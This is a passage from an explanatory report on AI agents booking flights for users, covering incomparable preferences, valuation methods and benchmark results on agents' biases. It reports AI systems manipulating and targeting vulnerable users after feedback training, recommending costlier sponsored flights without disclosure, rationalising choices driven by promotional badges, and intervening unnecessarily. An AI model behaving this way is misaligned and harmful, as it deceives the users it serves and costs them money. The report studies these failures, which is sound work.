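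A later experiment suggests that the incentive is real for language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulative or deceptive tactics. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average satisfaction score or a spot check of ordinary conversations could easily miss this. The simulated users may have been easier to manipulate than real people, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how common it is in agents that people use.

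The wording of a question about preferences can affect the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests rewordings meant to make people's answers better fit the model a learning program uses to interpret them. One rewording helped the program learn more accurate goals, while another had mixed results. The purpose was better measurement, but an agent could use the same technique to get answers that suit it.

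In response, Kanwal and Tran argue that influence is unavoidable, so developers should regulate it rather than try to eliminate it. They want changes in people's preferences to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection, and to leave people more able to act for themselves. These standards are reasonable, but someone still has to decide whether a particular change meets them. For example, a traveller who has come to love D after months of the agent's encouragement may sincerely approve of the change.

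For flights, the agent's developer can easily measure part of the agent's influence by randomly varying which flight comes first and how the agent describes it. If users pick D much more often when it is at the top of the list, the agent shouldn't treat all of those choices as evidence that their time has become more valuable.

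## Do a person's preferences always settle the choice?

Most of the methods described so far assume that one flight is best for the user and the agent only has to find it. But a user may know exactly what B and D would be like and still not prefer either. They may like the two equally, in which case the agent can toss a coin. To check this, the agent tells the user that D now costs 880 dollars instead of 900. The user prefers the cheaper D to the old one, so if they liked B and the old D equally, they should now prefer D to B. If they still can't choose, they did not like the two flights equally.

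This is the small-improvement test, which Wang credits to the philosophers Derek Parfit and Joseph Raz. Write x ≻ y when the user prefers x to y, x ~ y when they find the two equally good, and D⁺ for the cheaper version of D. Then

if B ~ D and D⁺ ≻ D, it follows that D⁺ ≻ B.

A user who doesn't prefer D⁺ to B therefore can't find B and D equally good. If they also prefer neither flight to the other, B and D are incomparable for them (Wang's word is "incommensurable"), and their preferences are incomplete. Standard decision theory rules this out with the completeness axiom, under which any two options are either ranked or equally good.

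Wang's main example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Learning that he could contribute slightly more to the war would not have settled his choice. Ordinary decisions can have the same structure, such as choosing between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper.

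People can compare some options that trade money against time, even though the two are different kinds of thing. The user who can't choose between B and D would easily choose A over a 60-hour flight that costs a dollar less. Whether two options are incomparable depends on the person as well as the options, so another traveller might rank B and D immediately.

### Is it only a lack of knowledge?

Some philosophers believe that one of the two options is always better, or the two are equal, and the person just can't tell which is true. Wang calls this a minority position and cites Paul Forrester as a defender.

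The small-improvement test doesn't refute it. Suppose an hour is worth 60 dollars to the user, but they don't know that. With time counted at that rate, D costs 1,440 dollars and B costs 1,450, so D is slightly better. The user can't detect the 10-dollar difference, and may not detect the 30-dollar difference after the discount either. They hesitate both times, like someone with no settled trade-off. If an hour is instead worth 58.33 dollars to them and they don't know it, B and D are equally good before the discount, and the user could still hesitate both times.

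Wang replies that the student's choice would be hard even if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, because the question of how to weigh the two values would remain. But someone who thinks the difficulty is a lack of knowledge can answer that the student would still not know how much each consequence matters. Wang disagrees with that view but chooses not to argue against it, so the dispute remains open.

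Whether there is always a fact about which flight is better for the user affects what an agent could learn. If there is, an agent with enough data might know that D is best while the user is still hesitating, but if there is no such fact, more data can't reveal one.

People can also form new preferences. Wang says that we often resolve hard choices by deliberating until we prefer one option, without learning anything new about the consequences. The user may hesitate on Monday and prefer D on Tuesday, and the agent would be wrong to conclude that they had preferred D all along.

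### Why optimisation and choice data miss it

A weighted sum gives every flight a total, so whatever value the agent puts on an hour, it will either rank B and D or declare a tie. The sum can't represent a user who neither prefers one of the two flights nor considers them equally good.

The agent also can't tell from the Pareto set whether the user prefers one of B and D, likes them equally or can't compare them, because the set contains both options in all three cases. Wang illustrates this with two bundles of fruit, one of three apples and four oranges and the other of one apple and seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, so both can be Pareto-optimal whether a shopper likes them equally or can't compare them.

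Past choices have the same limitation. If someone goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona, they may have preferred it from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after some thought. The booking looks the same in each case. An agent that treats every booking as evidence of a preference would therefore infer from an arbitrary pick of D that the user's time is valuable.

Measuring the agent's uncertainty by its entropy doesn't reliably identify incomparable options. Wang points out that entropy can also be high because the options are equally good or because the agent lacks information.

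An agent could instead let people say that they can't compare two options, as in Drago and colleagues' model. Wang doubts this would work for collecting data from whole populations, because most people don't distinguish "I can't compare these" from "I like them equally" or "I'm not sure", and a small group of trained experts wouldn't represent everyone else. The objection is weaker when an agent has only one user. The agent needs only that user's answers, and it can tell these answers apart by offering a small discount on one flight instead of explaining the terms.

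Language models complicate the argument because they readily produce text describing a choice as hard. In Wang's view, such a model plays the role of a decision maker by predicting text and does not weigh objectives of its own. On this view, even a model that accurately predicted which choices people find hard would only be reproducing a human pattern. This distinction matters less to someone booking a flight, who would be well served by accurate predictions of which choices they find hard. But Wang also doubts that such predictions are feasible in practice, because the training data rarely distinguishes incomparability from equality or uncertainty.

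### Why human review isn't a sufficient remedy

The philosopher Ruth Chang recommends that a machine facing a hard choice stop and wait for human input. Wang gives two reasons why this often won't work. Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to step in. A self-driving car may constantly face hard choices about how to distribute risk, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous. People also delegate so that they don't have to make every decision themselves, and constant requests for input would defeat that purpose.

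Another problem follows from the rest of Wang's argument. An agent can return the hard choices to the user only if it can recognise them. Otherwise it has to return every choice or use some other test, such as the ticket price, which may miss choices the user would find hard.

Wang doesn't conclude that agents must always recognise hard choices. Ordinary software has made decisions for people for decades without recognising them, although AI agents tend to be more general and less closely supervised. He suggests focusing on agents that don't choose very often or very fast. An agent that books flights fits that description, so his point about speed hardly applies to it.

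If nobody reviews the choice, the agent can pick at random. Wang thinks this is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for a choice like the student's. Chang thinks there is something wrong with tossing a coin even between holidays.

A series of random picks can also leave the user worse off. Suppose an agent has reserved D at 880 dollars. It swaps D for B because neither is better for the user, and later swaps B for D at 900 dollars for the same reason. The user ends up with the original flight for 20 dollars more. The agent can prevent this by remembering the options it gave up and refusing any option that is worse than one of them.

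A more ambitious idea is to let the agent deliberate until it prefers one option. Wang says that no known AI system can revise its own objectives the way people do, and that building one that can might make it harder to keep its goals aligned with ours. He adds that some trade-offs may be for humans to make even if a machine could make them. In a delegated booking, the user's preference is what counts, so an agent that came to prefer D would not have determined whether the user prefers it.

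### Testing several valuations at once

Wang suggests that an agent could recognise hard choices by using several scalarisations together. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare an undecided person to a jury whose members each have a different but acceptable ranking.

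In an agent, each juror would be a set of weights. The agent would treat one option as better only if it scored better under every acceptable set. If two options scored the same under every set, they would be equal. If their ranking differed between sets, the choice would be hard. The table applies this to the flights, adding the price to the dollar value of the travel time.

| Value of an hour | A | B | C | D at 900 | D at 880 |
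|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 dollars | 1,100 | 1,075 | 1,155 | 1,215 | 1,195 |
| 40 dollars | 1,200 | 1,150 | 1,220 | 1,260 | 1,240 |
| 50 dollars | 1,400 | 1,300 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,330 |
| 60 dollars | 1,600 | 1,450 | 1,480 | 1,440 | 1,420 |
| 70 dollars | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,610 | 1,530 | 1,510 |

Suppose every value from 40 to 70 dollars is acceptable to the user. B is better at values below about 58 dollars and D is better above that, so the agent treats the choice as hard. If D becomes 20 dollars cheaper, the dividing line moves to 55 dollars. Neither option is better across the whole range, so the method still gives the right answer on the small-improvement test. If only values from 35 to 50 dollars are acceptable, B is better at all of them, and the agent can book it.

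The agent also learns more than it would from the Pareto set, because every valuation from 40 to 70 dollars ranks B above A and C, leaving only B and D. A large enough discount on D would also settle the choice, since every valuation in that range favors D once it costs less than 790 dollars. Between 790 and 970 dollars, the best option depends on the valuation. The method isn't safe for every user, though. Each juror here is a weighted sum, so the agent would discard C even for someone who has to arrive within 14 hours.

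#### Ignorance looks the same

Suppose a second user values an hour at exactly 45 dollars, but the agent knows only that the figure is between 40 and 70. The agent would consider the same valuations as for the first user and get the same split, before and after the discount. It can't tell from the calculation alone whether a user has no settled trade-off or has one that it doesn't know.

Wang expects his method to be compared with robust optimisation, which looks for choices that hold up across a range of possible weights. He says that robust optimisation uses a continuous range and assumes that one set of weights in it is correct, while his method uses separate, precise sets and assumes that no single one is correct. Using separate sets makes no difference for these flights. Their totals rise in straight lines, so comparing two flights at 40 and 70 dollars gives the same result as comparing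 them across the whole range. Whether a single set is correct is an assumption that the developer makes, and the agent cannot check it from the scores.

The assumption still affects what the agent should do next. For the second user, B's worst-case regret is 70 dollars and D's is 110, so B is the safer booking, and more questions could reveal that it is the best one. For someone with no settled trade-off, regret has no definite value because there is no correct valuation to calculate it from.

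Further questions might distinguish the two users. The second user's answers should keep narrowing the range of valuations until B is best under all that remain, while the first user's answers should stop narrowing it at some point. This works only if users can say that they can't choose. If the agent insists on an answer to "B or D?" and the first user arbitrarily says B, B will be best under every remaining valuation, and the hard choice will seem to have disappeared.

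If the user can decline to choose, the agent can repeat the question with D discounted to 880 dollars. A user who likes the flights equally and notices the discount will take D. A user who declines again may have no settled trade-off, or one they haven't worked out yet. The agent can therefore distinguish the user's hesitation from its own ignorance, but it can't tell from these answers why the user is hesitating.

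The agent also needs to know which valuations are acceptable, and Wang doesn't explain how to find them. A range of 20 to 80 dollars would leave A, B and D, and the agent would hardly ever reach a decision, but if the range were too narrow, it would again invent preferences. Wang presents the proposal as an untested concept and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one set of weights.

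### How language models handle undetermined choices

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models with a rule much like Wang's. The agent should act if some option is acceptable under every possibility that the instructions leave open. If each possibility has an acceptable option but no single option is acceptable under all of them, it should ask. If no option meets the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

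In one example, four people are choosing among four apartments, and the rule is to pick the one whose worst ranking from any resident is highest. The agent doesn't know which of two apartments the first resident prefers. For one pair, the first apartment wins whichever the resident prefers, so the agent should choose it without asking. For another pair, the winner depends on the resident's preference. If the residents instead want a rent of at most 7,000 and a commute of at most 18 minutes, and no apartment offers both, the agent should suggest raising the rent limit to 10,000 or the commute limit to 52 minutes.

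The main test had 4,320 tasks of this kind, covering apartments, meetings, object allocation and matching between two groups. Half could be settled without intervention. The table shows how often two of the models chose the correct type of response.

| Correct response | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 2,160 | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| Ask about a preference | 720 | 97.8% | 97.4% |
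| Ask which decision rule to use | 720 | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| Relax a requirement | 720 | 100% | 98.6% |

Both models nearly always noticed when they needed to ask or relax something, and most of their errors were unnecessary interventions. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened unnecessarily in 11.3 per cent of the tasks where it should have acted, and acted too soon in 5.5 per cent of the others. Across all tasks, the error rates were 7.4 per cent for Astra, 8.5 for Gemini, 12.8 for Claude and 16.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model.

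Astra recognised all 720 tasks that required relaxing something, but none of its answers passed the full check because it never put the resulting choice in the field the checking program read. The original instructions hadn't consistently specified that field, so the test is partly at fault.

More explicit instructions also improved the decisions. On a subset of 2,160 tasks, Li and colleagues specified the required answer in detail and asked for evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. Astra's error rate fell from 7.4 to 2.4 per cent, Claude's from 14.3 to 5.8 and Gemini's from 7.9 to 3.0. An agent booking a flight could likewise list the best flight for each plausible value the traveller places on an hour of their time, then decide whether to ask the traveller.

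Older models often made the opposite mistake. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. The ranking doesn't always settle the answer. For example, someone who ranks a direct flight above a sea view, a good breakfast and a late checkout hasn't said whether they would give up the direct flight for all three of the others.

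With a complete ranking of 50 items, the models were always right when one bundle was better item by item. When neither was, GPT-5.2 said in 17 per cent of cases that it couldn't decide, and the other models said so in 10 per cent or fewer. When they did choose, the models nearly always picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even if the other contained more than 20 items. Few answers stated this rule as an assumption, and counting those answers as correct raised the best score only to 23 per cent. Letting the models write code didn't help, because they built the same assumption into their programs.

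Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models lists of pairwise comparisons and asked them to compare two items that no chain of comparisons connected. Claude and Gemini often ranked the items anyway on invented grounds, such as a typing error in the list. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B usually answered correctly that the items couldn't be ranked, but they also missed real chains and called comparable items incomparable.

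When "not enough information" was offered as an answer, all four models were close to perfect on the pairs with no answer, but some chose it too often. Claude's accuracy fell from 100 to 33 per cent on pairs connected by a chain of nine comparisons. The effect of offering this option may help explain why the two studies found opposite errors. Li and colleagues always told the models that they could ask or relax a requirement, while Hosseini and colleagues' basic questions didn't mention that an answer might be impossible. The models and tasks also differed, so the wording probably isn't the whole explanation.

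Neither study tested a user whose preferences are incomplete. In both, the models lacked information, and Li and colleagues assumed that the user had a complete ranking, so one good question would always supply a missing comparison. Researchers could test the harder case by giving a simulated user a range of acceptable valuations, such as 40 to 70 dollars an hour, instead of a single hidden utility function. The simulated user would decline to choose whenever the better option depended on which valuation was used, and researchers could see whether the agent stopped asking or invented a preference.

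## Do agents follow the trade-offs they are given?

An agent may be told that an hour is worth 40 dollars to the user and still book D because D was at the top of the page. Researchers can look for such mistakes by changing one feature of an option at a time and checking whether the agent's choice changes. Moving an option on the page should never change the choice, but changing its price sometimes should, depending on the user's trade-off.

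### What agents choose when the user says nothing

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave four web agents 14 tasks on copies of well-known sites, including one modelled on Google Flights. When the instructions stated no preferences or values, the agents tended to take the shortest path to finishing the task and leaned towards frugal and conventional choices. The agents used more of the relevant filters when the instructions included one of 12 preferences or values, and the results generally reflected the instructions.

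The shortest way to complete a booking on a flight site might be to choose the first reasonable result without sorting by travel time. An agent that did this would get full marks on a test that counted only completed bookings.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, put a price on these default trade-offs. They had models choose between two hotel rooms on a user's behalf, 240 times. The rooms differed in price and six other features, such as the view and whether the booking was refundable. From the choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature and each extra dollar changed a room's utility, and then calculated

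willingness to pay for a feature = −(effect of the feature on utility) / (effect of one extra dollar on utility).

For example, if a harbour view raises utility by 0.5 and each extra 100 dollars lowers it by 0.25, the model is acting as if the view were worth 200 dollars. The same calculation on flight bookings would give the dollar value an agent implicitly puts on an hour.

Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro generally paid more for the features than people had in an earlier study. That study covered one hotel in Hong Kong and dates from 2015, so Reusens and colleagues use it only to give a sense of scale. They left out several smaller models because their results made no economic sense. Some of these models kept choosing the first room whatever it offered, or chose as if higher prices were better.

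Newer models also differ from one another. In an example from *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three other models chose a cheaper three-star hotel over a more expensive four-star one, regardless of which was listed first. Gemma3 4B, DeepSeek-R1 7B and Phi-4 Mini chose the four-star hotel. Either choice could suit some users, but someone who switched models might get a different hotel from the same request. Users also can't assume that agents generally err in the same direction and correct for it, since the web agents were frugal while the hotel models paid extra.

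### Order, labels and persuasion

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ABxLab, a program that alters web pages before an agent sees them. In each trial, an agent looked at two similar products in an online shop and put one in the basket. The user had stated no preferences. In some trials, ABxLab added a short message to one product, such as a claim that it was a best seller or an expert's top pick. The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials, using 17 models, 50 pairs of products and ten messages. They also had 30 people make 50 choices each.

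The table shows how much each feature changed the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points. The last column comes from trials in which both products had the same rating and price.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | With message | With message, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
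| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

Not all of these effects are mistakes, although Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased. Choosing the cheaper or better-rated product is sensible when the user hasn't said what they want. Some messages also contained useful information, including "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which had the second-largest effect. GPT-4.1 Nano failed most clearly, because it chose the first product almost regardless of what it was.

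The comparison with people may also understate how much people care about price and ratings. If half of them prefer the cheaper product and half prefer a familiar brand, the average effect of price is close to zero even though everyone has a strong preference. Copies of one model share the same tendencies, so their preferences don't cancel out. With only 30 people, the effect of the messages was the only statistically significant one of the four.

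The size of a difference mattered little, which is more worrying for trade-offs. In a separate test, doubling the price had only a modest effect on most agents' choices, while small differences often had an effect too. To follow a rate of 40 dollars an hour, an agent has to take into account how much cheaper a flight is. At that rate, D is worth up to 240 dollars more than B. An agent that considers only which flight is cheaper would correctly choose B at the listed fares, but it would also wrongly choose B if D cost only 50 dollars more than B.

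In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested larger sets of options. They showed agents pages of eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the products' positions, labels, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product. The table shows how the chance of being chosen changed for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time, and how large a price increase a better position or label could offset.

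| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection with a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chance of selection with an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price increase offset by "Overall Pick" | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price increase offset by moving to the top row | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |

If Claude Sonnet 4 treated flights the same way, putting "Overall Pick" on D would have about the same effect as cutting its price from $900 to $470. The label might be informative if the site awards it for quality, but the user can't know how much weight the agent gives it.

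All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. Position also mattered when the agents received a plain list of data instead of a web page, so connecting an agent directly to an airline's system wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a correction for the old preference would have strengthened the new one.

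GPT-4.1 also made errors that no trade-off could justify. When all the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, the cheaper one dominated the others, but GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 per cent of the time.

Sellers can exploit these tendencies. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but a few raised the share by more than 15 points.

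### When the user does give instructions

Agents follow hard limits well. The newest models that Allouah and colleagues tested made almost no errors when the request specified a budget, a colour or a brand. An agent should therefore follow an instruction such as "under 14 hours" fairly reliably, provided it sees all the flights.

Agents have more trouble giving softer preferences the right weight. Cherep and colleagues told six of their models one thing about the user, such as that the user was on a tight budget. The agents then chose almost entirely by the feature mentioned. This is close to a lexicographic rule, which would mean booking A for a traveller on a tight budget.

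This tendency can also protect the user. When the agents read that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the persuasive messages had almost no effect. But in Allouah and colleagues' experiment, telling agents to ignore position had little effect. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and weakened the effect of "Overall Pick", but position still affected their choices.

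Gebreegziabher and colleagues included discounts, best-seller badges and similar promotions in six of their 14 tasks. The promotions often overrode the preferences in the instructions. The agents then gave reasons that made their choices seem consistent with the user's values. Asking an agent to explain a booking may therefore not reveal that a badge caused it.

In the hotel experiment, context about the user at least moved the models in the right direction. Reusens and colleagues told the models about the user's past choices, or described the user as a business traveller whose company was paying or a student on a small budget. Expensive past choices and the business trip raised the models' willingness to pay, while cheap past choices and the student description lowered it. But the experiment can't show whether it changed by the right amount, because there was no data on what real travellers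 would pay.

None of these experiments gave an agent an exact exchange rate and checked whether it used it. A researcher could adapt the hotel method to do this by telling the agent that an hour is worth 40 dollars, having it choose between many pairs of flights, and calculating the rate that its choices imply. If that rate were 70 dollars an hour, the agent would have understood the request but applied the wrong trade-off.

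### Sponsored flights

In the experiments so far, the pressure on the agent came from the page it was viewing. The company that runs the agent can also give it instructions that conflict with the user's interests. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* with 23 models acting as booking assistants. In instructions that a user wouldn't normally see, the company told the models that it had sponsorship agreements with certain airlines. The user needed a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one that cost about half as much.

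Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of cases. When the user seemed poor, only eight models recommended it more than half the time, and the rates fell to 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

Press reports of the study in June gave a different count. Landes reported in *Study Finds That AI Shopping Agents Are Manipulating Consumers* that 15 of the 23 models favoured the expensive option, and Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) said that all but eight did so in over half of cases. Both counts may come from a misreading of the result for poorer users, to whom only eight models recommended the sponsored flight most of the time.

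The schedules were comparable, so the sponsored flight was much like E, which costs more than B without being any better. The models therefore failed at something easier than applying a personal trade-off. They did take some account of what the user could afford. When the user had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the sponsored one 21.4 per cent of the time on average, though Claude 3 Haiku did so 82 per cent of the time.

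Wu and colleagues also instructed models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it in more than 90 per cent of cases, above their usual rates. Such an instruction can therefore fail badly, so a developer would have to test it on each model.

In another test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the model to book it. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about 94 per cent of the time. The alternative cost far more, and models that mentioned it failed to make the sponsorship clear in 65 per cent of cases on average. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so checking those statements for accuracy wouldn't have exposed the problem.

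Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the main test on ten open-weight models, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from the original study. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 17 per cent for Phi-4-mini to 81 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53 per cent. The researchers' first attempt gave a rate of only 4.7 per cent because the judging model often ran out of space before reaching a verdict, so such rates depend on technical details as well as on the models tested.

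When the user asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, the average fell to 1.0 per cent for the open-weight models and zero for the two from OpenAI. The request is only about 30 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so anyone can try it. However, the models had only two flights to put in the table, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a model could choose which of hundreds of flights to include.

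Allouah and colleagues found, by contrast, that a "Sponsored" label makes agents slightly less likely to choose a product. The results probably differ because the information about sponsorship came from different sources. In their experiment it was a label on a shop's page, which an agent can discount as advertising, whereas in the flight test it was part of the instructions from the company running the agent. A user's own agent might therefore resist advertising for a flight that a booking site's agent would promote.

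### Options the user never sees

A user who makes the final choice can reject a bad recommendation, but they can't choose an option the agent left out. Suppose a user wants the cheapest flight under 14 hours, and the agent shows them A, B and D. Only D is short enough, so they pick it and pay 900 dollars. They applied their preference correctly but paid 200 dollars more than they needed to, because the agent left out C, which takes 13 hours and costs 700 dollars.

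The loss caused by a shortlist is

loss = u(best available option) − u(best option on the shortlist),

where u is the user's utility. Choosing carefully can't reduce this loss. A longer list might, but it would also take more effort to read.

The agent might have left out C because another airline paid for placement, or because C was near the bottom of a page. It might also have used a method that looks thorough, such as listing the best flight for every possible value of an hour. That method gives only A, B and D, because C isn't the best flight at any of those values.

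This also makes the omission hard to detect in tests. Leaving out C costs nothing for users who value every hour equally, and even leaving out B never costs them more than about 64 dollars. If all the simulated users in a test were like this, the shortlist without C would get a perfect score. Developers should therefore include simulated users with deadlines and other limits, and measure how often the shortlist contains each user's best flight.

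The mistake can also affect later bookings. If the agent learns from the choice of D but ignores that it withheld C, it will have more reason to recommend expensive flights next month.

Even when an agent lists every option, its descriptions can influence the user. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, from UC San Diego, found that people were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries tended to be more positive than the reviews. An agent that summarised reviews of D but showed only the price and hours of C could have a similar effect without hiding either option.

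A user who suspects that the agent left out an option can search an independent comparison site for the cheapest flight under 14 hours. Maier and colleagues also recommend price-comparison sites to guard against sponsored recommendations. This check works best when the user can state a clear limit, but it requires them to do some of the work they had delegated.

### Making agents follow the user's trade-off

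When the user has given an exact rate, the simplest remedy is to have the language model collect the prices and hours, and let ordinary code pick the flight with the lowest weighted sum. Labels and persuasive messages aren't in the sum, so they can't affect this step, and order can matter only if two flights tie. The model could still search badly or leave out flights before the code runs.

Training might make the model more reliable. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a loyal agent as one that withholds information that the other side could use against the user, and doesn't let manipulative claims change its decision. Both behaviours matter for trade-offs. If the agent tells an airline's sales program that a traveller values an hour at 70 dollars, the airline could raise the price of D from 900 dollars to almost 970 before B became the better choice.

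Their benchmark has 10,298 examples of situations such as negotiating a price, contesting a decision and choosing a financial product. Even GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget while negotiating a rental, and changed its financial advice in response to invented endorsements. To train models to keep information private, the researchers had another language model play the opponent. It read each reply and tried to work out the user's private information. The training then rewarded

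U − 0.5 × L,

where U measures progress on the user's task and L measures how much the opponent could work out. An agent that refused to say anything would leak nothing, but it would also earn nothing for progress.

To train the model to resist manipulation, the researchers recorded the correct decision based on reliable evidence alone. They then added misleading claims and rewarded the model for making the same decision and giving reasons that the reliable evidence supported. A correct decision with unsupported reasons earned only half the reward, which could discourage the kind of rationalisation that the web agents produced.

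The researchers trained three small models: Qwen3-4B, Marin-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the two 8B models, leakage per reply fell by 31 to 44 percentage points. Decision accuracy rose by up to 29 points, and the share of reasons supported by the evidence rose by up to 49 points. Qwen3-4B did no worse after training on separate tests of mathematics and story reading, although the researchers checked this with only one training run.

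It isn't clear how well this would work outside the benchmark. The opponent didn't learn during training, whereas a real seller could adapt to a loyal agent. The misleading claims were fixed in advance, and the training and test examples came from the same process. The researchers also specified which evidence the agent could rely on. An agent on a travel site would have to decide for itself whether "Overall Pick" is an honest rating or an advertisement.

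The training also assumes that the threat comes from an outside party. In the sponsored-flight test, the threat came from the company running the agent. Huang and colleagues' framework has a user, an agent and an opponent, but no separate role for that company. A booking site could instruct a model with this training to promote D, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the model would refuse.

Independent tests could help users choose between agents. Allouah and colleagues suggest public dashboards showing how strongly each model responds to position, labels, price and ratings. Testers would have to repeat the measurements after every update. They should also test the complete booking service as well as the model, because the company's instructions to the model can change what the model recommends.

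## Dividing the decision between person and agent

Even when an agent searches thoroughly and applies the right trade-off, the user may want to keep part of the final choice. The table shows how four common ways of dividing that choice would work for a traveller who must arrive within 14 hours and otherwise wants the cheapest ticket. Flight C is best for them, but the agent favours D because it wrongly estimates that they value every hour at 70 dollars.

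| Arrangement | What the user controls | What happens to this traveller |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends one flight for approval | Whether the purchase goes ahead | They see D, which meets the deadline, and approve it |
| The agent offers a shortlist | The trade-off among the flights on the list | They buy C if the list includes it and D if it doesn't |
| The agent books within limits and reports | The limits | Limits of 14 hours and 800 dollars lead to C, but 14 hours and 1,000 dollars lead to D |
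| The agent books and allows cancellation | Whether the booking stands | They keep D unless they discover in time that C was 200 dollars cheaper |

Approval takes the least effort and stops purchases that the user plainly dislikes, but it gives the user nothing to compare. It can also become a formality, since a user who approves every flight without looking has left the choice to the agent. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a study for the French data protection authority, describes a similar case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. Bank employees formally decided on each loan but always followed the score, so a European court ruled in December 2023 that the score was itself an automated decision.

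Occasional checks on a shopping agent don't help much, according to a simulation in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026). In the simulation, a platform and its sellers exploit agents' tendency to favour certain positions on a page. When shoppers ignored the agent 10 per cent of the time and picked the best product themselves, the harm fell by 9 per cent. Ignoring it 20 per cent of the time cut the harm by 20 per cent, and ignoring it 50 per cent of the time cut it by 59 per cent. The assumption that shoppers always find the best product favours overriding the agent. But the simulated overrides happen at random, while real shoppers might override mainly the worst recommendations.

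A shortlist lets the user make the trade-off, but only among the flights the agent includes. It also has to be short, since people seem to lose track when weighing somewhere between three and five things.

Limits suit repeated bookings because the user sets them once, but they need to be tight and cover both objectives. With limits of 1,000 dollars and 16 hours, the agent could book E, which costs more and takes longer than B, and truthfully report that it had stayed within the limits.

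Allowing cancellation lets the agent act before the last seat sells, but cancelling doesn't restore the user's original choice. The fare for C may have risen by the time they cancel D. People who weigh losses more heavily than gains may also keep whichever flight they already hold, so users often end up keeping D when an agent books it provisionally.

### When to hand back a choice

The agent should ask when the answer is likely to be worth more than the interruption. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this idea to LookOut, a program that read a user's emails and helped schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then either waited, asked or opened the calendar. It follows from Horvitz's equations that acting is better than waiting when this probability is above

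p* = L / (L + G),

where L is what the user loses if the action is unwanted and G is what they gain if it is wanted. Suppose an agent is considering buying B before the user has confirmed the trip, because it expects the fare to rise by 50 dollars. If the ticket is non-refundable, L is 550 dollars and the agent should be 92 per cent sure that the user will travel. If cancelling costs only ten dollars' worth of trouble, 17 per cent is enough.

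The same reasoning gives a rule for handing back a choice among flights. The agent should ask if

P × [(1 − r) × R + r × k] > c + d,

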